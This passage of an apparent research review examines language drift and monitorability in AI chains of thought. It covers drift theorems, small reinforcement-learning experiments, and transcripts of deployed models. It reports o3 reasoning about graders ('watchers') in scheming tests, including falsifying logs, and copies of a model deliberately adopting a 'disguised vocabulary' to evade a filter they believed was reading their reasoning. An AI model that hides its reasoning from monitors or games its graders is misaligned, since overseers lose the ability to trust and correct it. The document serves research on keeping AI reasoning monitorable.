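A perfect model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the perfect model has infinite drift. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model within the cap ε produces a model that scores higher. No model within the cap can beat the best one there, so the blend must lie beyond the cap. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept increasing drift if they want to keep advancing the most capable models with this kind of training.

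### High drift in plain English

The third theorem would be alarming if high drift meant unreadable text, but it doesn't. Suppose people solve a problem in two equally common ways, both in plain English, and a model uses one of them with probability *e*. Its drift is

½ ln(½ / *e*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *e*))

At *e* = 0.01, this divergence is about 1.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At *e* = 0.000001, it is about 6.21 nats, and it approaches infinity as *e* approaches zero. Yet everything the model writes is plain English, and the only change is its settling on one method.

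Suppose a second model writes gibberish 99% of the time and writes exactly as people do the other 1% of the time. It gives each human text one hundredth of the probability that text has in human writing, so its drift is about ln 100, or 4.61 nats. By this measure, it has drifted less than the model that nearly always uses the same readable method.

Greater accuracy also counts as drift. If people get a question wrong 30% of the time and a model gets it wrong 1% of the time, the difference in their answers alone adds 0.78 nats. If the model errs only once in a million attempts, it adds 3.53 nats. The perfect model in the proof has infinite drift because it no longer makes mistakes that people make, and it would have infinite drift even if its chains of thought had not changed.

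Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift could come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it is still language drift. On a problem that people struggle with, most human chains of thought lead to a wrong answer. If a model wrote the same text and then gave the right answer, it would have to be interpreting the words differently. This is a good argument about that model, but a model could also write a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of, as a good mathematician does. It would have moved away from what people usually write without changing what any word means.

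The theorem also depends on the direction of the divergence. The reverse, D_KL(π ‖ *P*), is large when a model writes things that people would not write, which is closer to the worry about strange text. In the example with two methods, it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model could be perfectly accurate with a finite reverse divergence by producing only the human chains of thought that end in the correct answer. If a proportion *p* of human attempts succeed, this model's reverse divergence is ln(1/*p*), which is 0.36 nats for *p* = 0.7 and 6.9 nats for *p* = 0.001. Raising the cap above ln(1/*p*) would bring no further reward.

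The third theorem therefore does not prove that developers must give up monitorability to improve performance. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring can work only if the chain of thought carries information about the output, and that it can still fail, partly because the monitor may not extract that information. A model's distance from human writing habits measures neither the information in its text nor a monitor's ability to extract it.

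Sullivan and Koller caution that they have not established how steep the trade-off is. For some tasks, a model may need only a little drift to reach a score that is good enough in practice. Considering answers alone, 99% accuracy requires 0.78 nats of drift if people succeed 70% of the time, but 4.59 nats if they succeed once in a thousand attempts. Problems beyond most people's abilities could thus require more drift, but nobody knows how much readability a model would have to lose. The experiments described below do not test the third theorem.

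### Thirty small training runs

If the reward only permits drift, something else must cause it. Sullivan and Koller suspect that models drift when a task forces them to learn new behaviour. Reinforcement learning often just makes a model produce its existing good solutions more reliably, which researchers call sharpening. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that this training mostly preserves what the original model could solve, and that the trained model loses access to more correct solutions than it gains. According to *Sparse but Critical*, the training changes the model's predictions at only a small fraction of tokens. A model that can solve a task by sharpening has little need for new language.

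To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with written solutions. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for a total of 30 runs.

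They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured whether other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of the way through, and had three small instruction-trained models guess the final answer from the partial text alone, without the question. A guess counted as successful if it matched the original model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The design draws partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which examines whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones.

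In the table below, the legibility rows compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Each figure is the area between the two legibility curves across the cut-off points, not a percentage. A negative figure means readers followed the reasoning less well after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (%) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
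| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Legibility difference, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama and Gemma harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. More accurate models might simply write clearer text, so the researchers also compared checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) with similar accuracy. In that comparison, the differences for outside readers were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen.

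Qwen seems to be the exception because it could already do the task. After answering a question, the base models kept generating and answering new ones, and the scoring used only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was correct in 20% of cases, and in another 41% its first answer was correct but further text followed. About two-thirds of its improvement could therefore come from learning to stop. These two figures added up to 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so they had much more to learn.

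This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on only three models, which also differ in their training data and tokenizers. Training one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task would separate the effect of novelty from the effects of those other differences. Gemma drifted less than Llama, though the task was even harder for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller explain that when a model almost never succeeds, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from and hardly changes the model. If this is right, drift should be greatest on tasks that are new to a model but that it can sometimes solve.

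Sullivan and Koller also replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. After reinforcement learning, the Llama and Gemma runs were worse at reading one another than the runs trained on written solutions were. They infer that each run developed its own linguistic habits, which would mean that a similarly trained model is not necessarily a good monitor.

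Another explanation is that supervised fine-tuning makes chains of thought unusually easy for models from sibling runs to read, because all the models imitate the same written solutions, while reinforcement learning provides no common style. To show that a model has developed its own language, researchers would need to find that it reads its own chains of thought much better than its siblings can, but the published comparison tests only the siblings.

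Some of the sample texts come close to a meaning shift. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog, less a 30% discount. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning calls the $100 the cost of the dog, although the dog's own price is neither given nor relevant. In another, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the Llama model writes "2 - 25 = 23". In a third, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more than Lily, and a Gemma model has to find how many they have together. It writes that Lily's total is 50 + 50 = 100, then adds 20 to get the correct answer, 120. The statement about Lily is literally false, but the sum works if her "total" means 50 friends for each girl.

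Sullivan and Koller present these examples as anecdotes. Readers can work out what each one means from the problem, so none of them is a convincing private concept. They might also be ordinary mistakes that happen not to affect the answer. Researchers could easily investigate the reversed subtraction by checking whether the model writes it whenever a problem says "fewer than", and whether putting the numbers in the usual order changes the result.

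The models do seem to use what they write. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of about 0.3 to 0.5 for the Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 0.8 to 0.9 for the Qwen ones. This makes it less likely that the text merely provides extra positions for computation, as in the filler experiments. But part of the drop may occur because reasoning about the wrong problem misleads the model.

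Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters are very small by current standards, and Sullivan and Koller used only one dataset. Their models' text stays much more readable than the strangest text from leading models. Models of this size may be unable to find a useful code even when training rewards it. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, rewarding maths reasoning that was both correct and hard to read never produced reasoning that was both unreadable and useful.

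### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A much larger model changed its language when its developer neither rewarded nor penalized style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, which went straight from learning to predict text to reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

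Bilingual readers can follow language mixing, so it is not a private concept. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether it counts as drift under their definition, because bilingual people often switch languages too. Still, mixing shows that a model's style can change when training rewards only the answer.

Switching languages may even be useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning as the main trigger for switching between English and Chinese, and finds that forcing a model to use one language lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports more mixing on harder tasks, and the most when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), models learning to solve translated maths problems drifted back to the language that dominated their original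 training. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model away from the language its user expects and towards one that is widely understood.

DeepSeek tried to make the next model, R1, easier to read. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as a guide for rewriting more. DeepSeek then trained R1 on this material before further reinforcement learning, and added a language-consistency reward:

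language reward = words in the target language / all words

To measure how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency fell steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Performance with the reward was comparable on maths and slightly lower on coding. Sullivan and Koller consider this evidence for their third theorem. It shows that a rule about language can reduce performance somewhat, but the rule restricts which language the model uses, not how far its output is from human writing overall. The loss can also be larger, since *Cross-lingual Collapse* found that rewarding the target language could sacrifice up to about 30% of the gain in accuracy.

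A language-consistency reward can't detect a change in what a word means. "The route is tidy" would get the full reward for English however the model used "tidy", and so would "Lantern lantern lantern". The reward also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps to one language. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's work, that R1 may reason in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese.

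R1's readable style is also poor evidence that reinforcement learning naturally preserves human language. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) that R1's human-like patterns may owe much to the filtered and corrected examples it was trained on. R1-Zero better shows what the reward does by itself, although it also began with habits learned from human text.

### Penalties on distance and length

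The usual penalty for straying from earlier writing habits measures the distance to a reference model, often an earlier version of the model in training. DeepSeek's version has the form

β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence runs from the trained model to the reference, so it is large when the trained model writes text that the reference would rarely write. This discourages gibberish but lets the model choose fairly freely among ordinary phrasings. In that respect it is a better safeguard than a cap on drift as Sullivan and Koller define it.

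But the penalty may do little to stop gradual change. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counted earlier drift.

The penalty might also favour less visible forms of drift, such as giving a familiar word a new meaning. Suppose a model would benefit from a short label for a new distinction. If the reference gives "tidy" a probability of one in a thousand at that point in the text, always writing it there produces a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Always writing an obscure symbol with a probability of one in a billion produces 20.7 nats. Reusing the familiar word therefore brings a smaller penalty, and as Schulz pointed out, a penalty of this kind might miss the word's change in meaning. This follows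 from the formula, but nobody observed it in these training runs.

A penalty on length gives the model a reason to want such labels. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used the reward

*R* = correct − 0.005 × length

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the number of tokens. Replacing "every connection allows at least twelve minutes" with "tidy" would save about six tokens and earn an extra 0.03. If both versions led to the right answer, training would favour the shorter one. Combined with a penalty on distance, this would push a model towards short, familiar words with more packed into them. Odd words in the transcripts of leading models might have such an origin, but a model can also save tokens by leaving out repetition, grammar or useful checks.

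In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B shortened its responses at the expense of its reasoning. After 50 training steps, its average response to GSM8K problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward, calculated from the formula, still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 because the gain from shorter responses outweighed the loss from wrong answers. If the model had found an efficient private shorthand, its accuracy should have held up better. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) likewise found that stronger length penalties shortened responses faster but also made training accuracy fall faster.

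The design of the penalty matters. The forum post *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training Qwen3-4B with a reward that favours brevity only among correct answers, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. The model kept its accuracy on a recent mathematics competition, and the post reports no degenerate behaviour. On a separate test, when a hint changed the model's answer, the model was more likely than before to say it had relied on the hint. It also took more shortcuts on some tasks, such as checking a text for spelling mistakes paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word.

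OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* nevertheless lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become less useful to monitors over time. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning. The improvement depends strongly on the training data, and diverse data and practice in following instructions play a critical role.

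## Transcripts of deployed models: shorthand, jargon and shifted meanings

Leading commercial models sometimes write much stranger text than Sullivan and Koller's small models, but outsiders mainly see the excerpts and statistics that developers and evaluators choose to publish. Nobody designed the odd words in this text, so they come closer to showing what models do on their own than neologisms or gibberish prompts do. However, researchers usually only read the text and don't alter it to see what changes, and how they chose their samples limits what they can conclude.

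### How o3 came to write about "watchers"

The most detailed study of shifting vocabulary is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, which OpenAI published in March 2026. It concerns o3. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, when that reasoning goes beyond anything in the scenario.

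The researchers examined o3 at several points during reinforcement learning that aimed to make it more capable, before any safety training. They studied its vocabulary in five test scenarios. In one, the model records values that exceed a required threshold and has a reason to falsify the log. In another, it answers a private survey about possible upgrades and then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. The others are a quiz in which a high score has unwelcome consequences, an impossible programming task and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers chose these five for technical convenience and give no principled reason for combining them. All five come from a set of tests for scheming, so the results do not measure how often o3 used a word in ordinary work.

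The researchers tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early in training, o3 rarely used them. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. Suppose the model is falsifying a log and writes that "the watchers may notice". A reader would probably think of inspectors at the fictional site, but late in training the phrase would be more likely to mean whoever or whatever was grading the model.

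Part of this apparent shift in meaning could have a simpler explanation, which is that o3 reasoned more about oversight in general over the same period. The share of samples in which it said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Someone who starts writing more about rivers will more often use "bank" to mean the side of a river, even though their understanding of the word has not changed. Likewise, o3 may always have been able to use "watchers" to mean graders and simply had more occasion to do so later. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving early and late versions of the model the same passage containing "watchers" and testing whom each version takes the word to mean.

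In the log scenario, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the change. Reasoning about being evaluated also does not seem to be a verbal habit that appears everywhere. In one version of the quiz, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another that scoring below it would. This reasoning increased significantly over training only in the first version. These measurements covered reasoning about evaluation as a whole, so they do not show that any particular word depends on the incentive.

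### Why the shifted words were hard to find

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear when o3's reasoning degenerates, were much easier to spot. To find those, researchers had compared the frequency of each word in chains of thought with its frequency in ordinary web text and looked for extreme outliers. In effect, they looked for words with a high ratio:

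*r*(*w*) = (frequency of *w* in chains of thought) / (frequency of *w* on the web)

Counting words reveals a change in a word's meaning only when the word also becomes unusually common. In an invented example, a word that occurs once per million words on the web and 500 times per million in a model's reasoning has an *r* of 500 and stands out. If a word occurs 20 times per million in both, *r* is 1, even if the model uses it in an entirely new sense every time.

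The published excerpts contain both obvious and subtle oddities. In the survey scenario, o3 writes about which answers would "maximize final reward" and then inserts "(makes illusions)" in the middle of the next sentence. Readers will notice the phrase but can ignore it and still follow the argument. Elsewhere in the same excerpt, o3 switches between "reward", "grade" and "score" as though they were interchangeable. Each word makes sense in its own sentence, so someone who read only that sentence would have no reason to question it.

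Manual review also limits which shifts researchers find, because they can list a word only after working out its new meaning. The study therefore shows that people can decode some shifted words, but not what proportion they can decode.

### A distinction that people do not usually make

The most interesting evidence for an unfamiliar concept in o3 comes from an experiment on its activations, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe in a footnote. They used pairs of texts, one suggesting an evaluation and the other real use, to find a direction in the activations that should separate the two. They then pushed the activations along that direction to see whether o3 would behave differently. It behaved better on some tests and worse on others, and in some cases pushing either way stopped the misaligned behaviour.

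The researchers take this as support for their view that "evaluation versus deployment" is not the right concept for this model. Their transcripts also support this view. In one, o3 refers to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same thing, while considering how a program might score its answer. If the model mostly distinguishes situations by whether something will check the result, it groups together evaluations, training and monitored use, which people normally treat as separate.

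Even so, this would be a fairly mild kind of private concept, since the previous sentence describes it in ordinary words. The evidence for it is also weak, because pushing activations in a badly chosen direction can have erratic effects too, and the researchers report no direction that worked better.

### "Redwood"

One of the words that o3 uses with a shifted meaning comes from the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research. The name also came up when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI quotes METR as reporting that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research.

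Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation, so this may not be a mistake about who ran the test. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. It sometimes appeared with phrases such as "PharmaQualityBot" or "Mine Safety", mostly when the model was recalling supposedly similar tasks that may never have existed.

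If they are right, METR's experienced evaluators took the word in its ordinary sense and drew the wrong conclusion, which is the kind of misreading covered by the test of no recovery from ordinary usage. But the model could also have been guessing that Redwood Research built the test. Text about AI safety often mentions Redwood Research in connection with tests of deception, and a model that had learned this association might name the organisation whenever it suspected such a test. Researchers could look for cases in which the model knows that another organisation built the test and still calls it a "Redwood" test, which would be hard to explain as a guess.

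Either way, the wider sense isn't hard to understand once someone points it out. People do much the same when they call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. But a reader who doesn't know about it may take the name literally and see no need to investigate.

### How much of this reaches users

The vocabulary study did not use the released version of o3. Between the end of this training and release, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the programming task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz. OpenAI's researchers cannot yet tell whether the model in the log scenario learned to behave well for better reasons or just stopped writing this kind of reasoning down. If it just stopped writing the reasoning down, the odd words would disappear from the transcripts without any change in the concepts behind them.

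Such reasoning seems to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI searched samples of recent traffic, confirmed the hits by hand, and found metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT. The two rates come from different models and are not comparable. They cover reasoning about oversight however the model words it, so they do not measure strange vocabulary.

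### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI's report on the abilities and risks of a later coding model, summarises tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 34 times the rate for GPT-5.

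According to Apollo, the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them. A Chinese word that replaces an English word with the same meaning is easy to translate. Apollo also reports that foreign words were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Foreign words in these loops may mean nothing.

An average rate doesn't show whether the tokens in another script are concentrated in a few transcripts or spread across many. If one transcript in a hundred fell into a loop and half its tokens were in another script, that alone would produce a rate of 0.5%, assuming the transcripts were equally long. A model that replaced an occasional word in every transcript could have the same average. OpenAI does not say how Apollo sampled the tokens. The tests concerned deception and sabotage and used a near-final version of the model, so the rate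 in ordinary programming could be different.

Counting scripts is also only a rough measure of language mixing. It misses German, Spanish and every other language written in the Latin alphabet, and it would not detect "watchers" or "Redwood".

### The card puzzle in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with additional safeguards. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a forum discussion, quotes an earlier finding that most models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning often wrote illegibly, and that Claude was the exception. Since Mythos 5, it is less clear that Claude is an exception.

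Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's training. Older Claude models summarised the transcripts, then summarised the summaries, and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read these summaries and some of the original transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few training tasks that required very long chains of thought, where the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The card gives no overall rate for such reasoning. The review might also have missed text that was strange but easy to summarise, because it relied mostly on summaries written by models.

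The worst case was a card puzzle that Mythos 5 worked on near the end of training. The model started in understandable English, but in most episodes with long reasoning its text gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published part of one transcript and called it an extreme example. The excerpt is full of cards, arrows, skull emojis and capital letters, and hyphens replace most of the spaces.

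Anthropic does not name the puzzle, but the notation fits a patience game like FreeCell. In such games, players build columns of cards downwards in alternating colours, and can move a card that is in the way into one of a few spare cells. Someone who knows the game can therefore decode much of the excerpt.

| Notation | Likely meaning | Evidence in the excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2 | Most moves of this form obey the rules of the game |
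| J♦-celled | The jack of diamonds is in a spare cell | Cells fill up when cards are "celled" |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | Two cells are occupied and one is free | The numbers always add up to three |
| ⟸ | Requires | Fits most uses, though not all |
| dig | Remove cards to reach those beneath | Fits every use |
| chunk-cap | How many cards can move together | Is 1 when the cells are full, as the usual rule predicts |
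| 💀 | This plan fails | Always follows an obstacle |
| rotator | The last free cell, which several cards use in turn | A guess from two uses |
| crack | Unknown | One use, without explanation |

The last part of the excerpt can then be followed as an argument. The six of spades occupies one of the three cells. Clearing column 1 puts the nine of hearts in the second cell, and clearing column 2 puts the four of clubs in the third. To clear column 6, the model needs a cell for the eight of hearts, but none is free. It therefore tries column 6 before column 2, which puts the eight of hearts in the third cell. The jack of diamonds then has nowhere to go, and the jack of hearts cannot move to the queen of spades until the jack of diamonds has moved. The model ends the attempt with three skulls and a drawn-out "ARGH".

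Some parts remain obscure. The Roman numerals refer to a list that came before the excerpt. The "chunk" is evidently a particular run of cards, but readers can't tell which one from the excerpt. They also can't judge whether the reasoning is correct without knowing the starting position of the cards. With that position and the whole transcript, a short program could replay the moves and test every entry in the table, so the puzzle is unusually suitable for checking a translation.

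The model uses the skull consistently, but the number of skulls seems to have no consistent meaning, so the notation can look more precise than it is. When four cards need cells at the same time, the model writes four skulls, which suggests that it is counting. But it follows the same three cards (the six of spades, the jack of diamonds and the nine of hearts) with two skulls in one place and three in another.

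Most of this notation is dense shorthand. Card symbols, arrows and ticks keep their normal meanings, and words like "dig" and "window" are ordinary metaphors. Pressure to save tokens cannot explain all of it, because the rows of skulls, repeated exclamation marks and German word "verdammt" ("damned") use tokens without adding information about the cards. The excerpt seems to combine efficient notation with something closer to a breakdown.

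### The return to ordinary English

Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person, so it could still write plainly. One likely reason for the switch is that a tool rejects a command it cannot parse and a confusing reply can earn a low score, while the reasoning in between may face no such pressure.

Because of this change of style, someone who reads only the replies and tool calls would find nothing unusual, however strange the reasoning that led to them. The change may also help researchers translate the notation. If the model writes a plain summary after a page of symbols, they can compare the two, though the summary may leave out or misrepresent part of the reasoning.

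Outside the few tasks with extreme notation, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It was generally full of jargon or telegraphic, and in rare cases included passages that were almost completely illegible. This finding rests partly on an automated audit with about 2,900 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model put the model being tested into a simulated situation, and a judge model scored the tested model's behaviour. One score was for "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as thinking text that is unlike human writing and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this than all three earlier Claude models in the comparison.

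The audit's example of illegible thinking is much easier to understand than the card puzzle. While investigating possible tampering with its files, the model wrote "the .bak证明 original dead=7". The Chinese word means roughly "prove", and ".bak" is a common ending for backup files. Once the reader translates that one word, the sentence is grammatical and means that the backup proves the original number was seven.

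In the same audit, Mythos 5 scored similarly to its two most recent predecessors on unfaithful thinking, in which the reasoning creates false expectations about the reply or vice versa. This suggests that reasoning can become harder to read without becoming more misleading. Reasoning in plain English can also mislead. In a training transcript, a later model, Claude Opus 5, settled on a score of 0.85 several times and then submitted 0.82 without explanation.

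In one incident, several copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems accidentally shared a workspace and began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was reading their reasoning and reacting to keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this deliberate disguise only once. The card notation is different because the model seems to have used it without thinking about a reader.

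### What changed in later Claude models

In its next large review, Anthropic did not clearly find the drift into dense notation that had been so notable in Mythos 5. The closest cases were single foreign-script tokens in otherwise coherent reasoning. The review appears in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, and covers about one and a half million training episodes from thousands of tasks. A Claude model summarised the episodes, various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the claims that seemed important.

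This is encouraging, but it doesn't show why the two models differed. They may have been trained on different tasks, and the card does not say whether Opus 5 trained on the card puzzle. The review covered only the final phase of training, which is probably a good phase to check because Mythos 5's puzzle notation appeared near the end. But 400 complete transcripts are a very small sample for detecting a rare behaviour.

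In the automated audit, the judge still flagged more illegible thinking in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although unfaithful thinking became less common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports slightly more illegible thinking than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5, a smaller model. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* reproduces an assessment that Sonnet 5's illegible thinking had increased somewhat and was mostly dense or repetitive text, with occasional tokens in the wrong language.

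The scores therefore did not rise steadily from one model to the next. Among the larger models, illegibility peaked with Mythos 5, and its successor was easier to read. Comparisons are fairly reliable within a single card, where the models face the same scenarios, but less so between cards, because Anthropic changed the scenarios and the judge. Mythos 5 judged the reasoning of Opus 5, and a model that writes dense shorthand might find other models' shorthand easier to follow than people do. None of the three cards reports a test with human readers.

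In the training transcript that Anthropic published as an example of Mythos 5.1 reasoning about a grader, the model uses the word "grader" rather than a shifted word like o3's "watchers". To measure how common such reasoning was, Anthropic gave another model a description of it and the full transcript, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. This method doesn't depend on a list of keywords, so it could also recognise reasoning about "watchers". But the judge would have to infer from context that the word meant graders, and it might make the same mistake as a human reader.

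### Jargon in replies to users

Users of these models also encounter dense writing. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic collected comments from its staff and from outside pilot users. Among the main complaints were that the model's writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered less explanation of its work. With Opus 5, staff mentioned occasional "glitchy" sequences, which often involved a temporary change of language. Anthropic says that none of this feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models, and it gives no figures for how often these problems occurred. People who send comments are more likely to mention a confusing reply than a clear one.

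A reply can be confusing even if every term in it has a clear meaning. Suppose a model has spent an hour on a program and has called one group of files "the chunk" throughout its reasoning. If it then tells the user that "the chunk still blocks the second window", the user can't understand the sentence because they haven't read the text that defines its terms. A visitor has the same problem when a colleague uses a team's internal abbreviations. The model's terms are private only because it hasn't explained them to the user, and anyone with access to the reasoning can look them up.

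Users can also ask the model what it meant. This will often be enough, although models sometimes make up an explanation, as Gemma did with its Ancient Greek etymology. An explanation of "Redwood" would be much harder to check than one of "the chunk", which a user can compare with the files.

### Four kinds of strange text

The published cases fall into four kinds, which call for different things from a reader.

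| Kind | Main cases | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Mythos 5's card notation and telegraphic reasoning | Knowledge of the subject, and time |
| Language mixing | Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | A dictionary |
| Meaning shift | "Watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "Redwood" in o3 | A reason to doubt the usual meaning, then many examples |
| Repetitive breakdown | Loops in GPT-5.3-Codex, repetitive passages in Sonnet 5 | Perhaps nothing, if the text has no meaning |

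A single transcript can contain several kinds of illegible text. The card puzzle transcript combines shorthand with a German word and rows of skulls, and GPT-5.3-Codex mixes languages more when it gets stuck in loops. An overall illegibility score adds these together, so a rise in the score is not enough to show that a model has developed new meanings.

As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, language mixing has little to do with private concepts. It would matter if a model used an English word and its Chinese translation to mean different things, because translation would then erase the distinction. Apollo describes the words as coherent substitutions, which gives no sign of this.

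Repetitive breakdown usually fails the test of consistent use, even if the repeated words sometimes help a model as filler tokens do.

Compression is relevant mainly because a model invents labels in the process. "Rotator" may stand for a useful idea about how different cards successively occupy the last free cell. The idea has no standard name, but one sentence can explain it, and a player who read the full transcript could probably confirm or correct the explanation. A label that Mythos 5 invents for a single puzzle is more like the *x* in an algebra problem, but it would be closer to a private concept if the model reused it across puzzles.

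The best candidates are words whose meanings have shifted, although the o3 words have not yet fully passed any of the three tests. The evidence is strongest for consistent use, because the researchers counted how often each word referred to something outside the scenario. Yet the use of "Redwood" varied between scenarios, and more reasoning about oversight could explain part of the change in the other words. The evidence that ordinary readers would misunderstand is suggestive for "Redwood" and weaker for "watchers", which people might well guess correctly if they knew that the model was taking a test.

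There is almost no evidence about how the particular words affect o3's behaviour. OpenAI cites earlier experiments in which o3's remarks about being in an alignment test influenced how often it misbehaved, so reasoning about being tested can affect its actions, but those remarks were in plain English. Researchers could replace "watchers" in o3's chains of thought with "graders" in some copies and "bystanders" in others. If "watchers" has come to mean graders, the first replacement should leave the model's behaviour unchanged and the second should change it. Researchers could then ask people unfamiliar with the study who the watchers were. If most answered "bystanders" while the model acted as though the word meant "graders", this would show that the word's meaning had shifted in o3 and that readers would miss a real distinction.

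## Tests of whether the strange text does any work

An odd passage in a chain of thought may hold information that the model uses later, or it may be a residue of training that does not affect the answer. Readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen remarks that o3's reasoning is often so tangled, and so dependent on its own vocabulary, that one transcript fits many incompatible explanations of the model's actions. To find out whether the words matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

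### Cutting out the illegible parts

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, graded the legibility of 14 models' reasoning and then tested whether the illegible parts contributed to the answers. DeepSeek's R1 answered the first 100 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, three times each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how illegible each chain of thought was.

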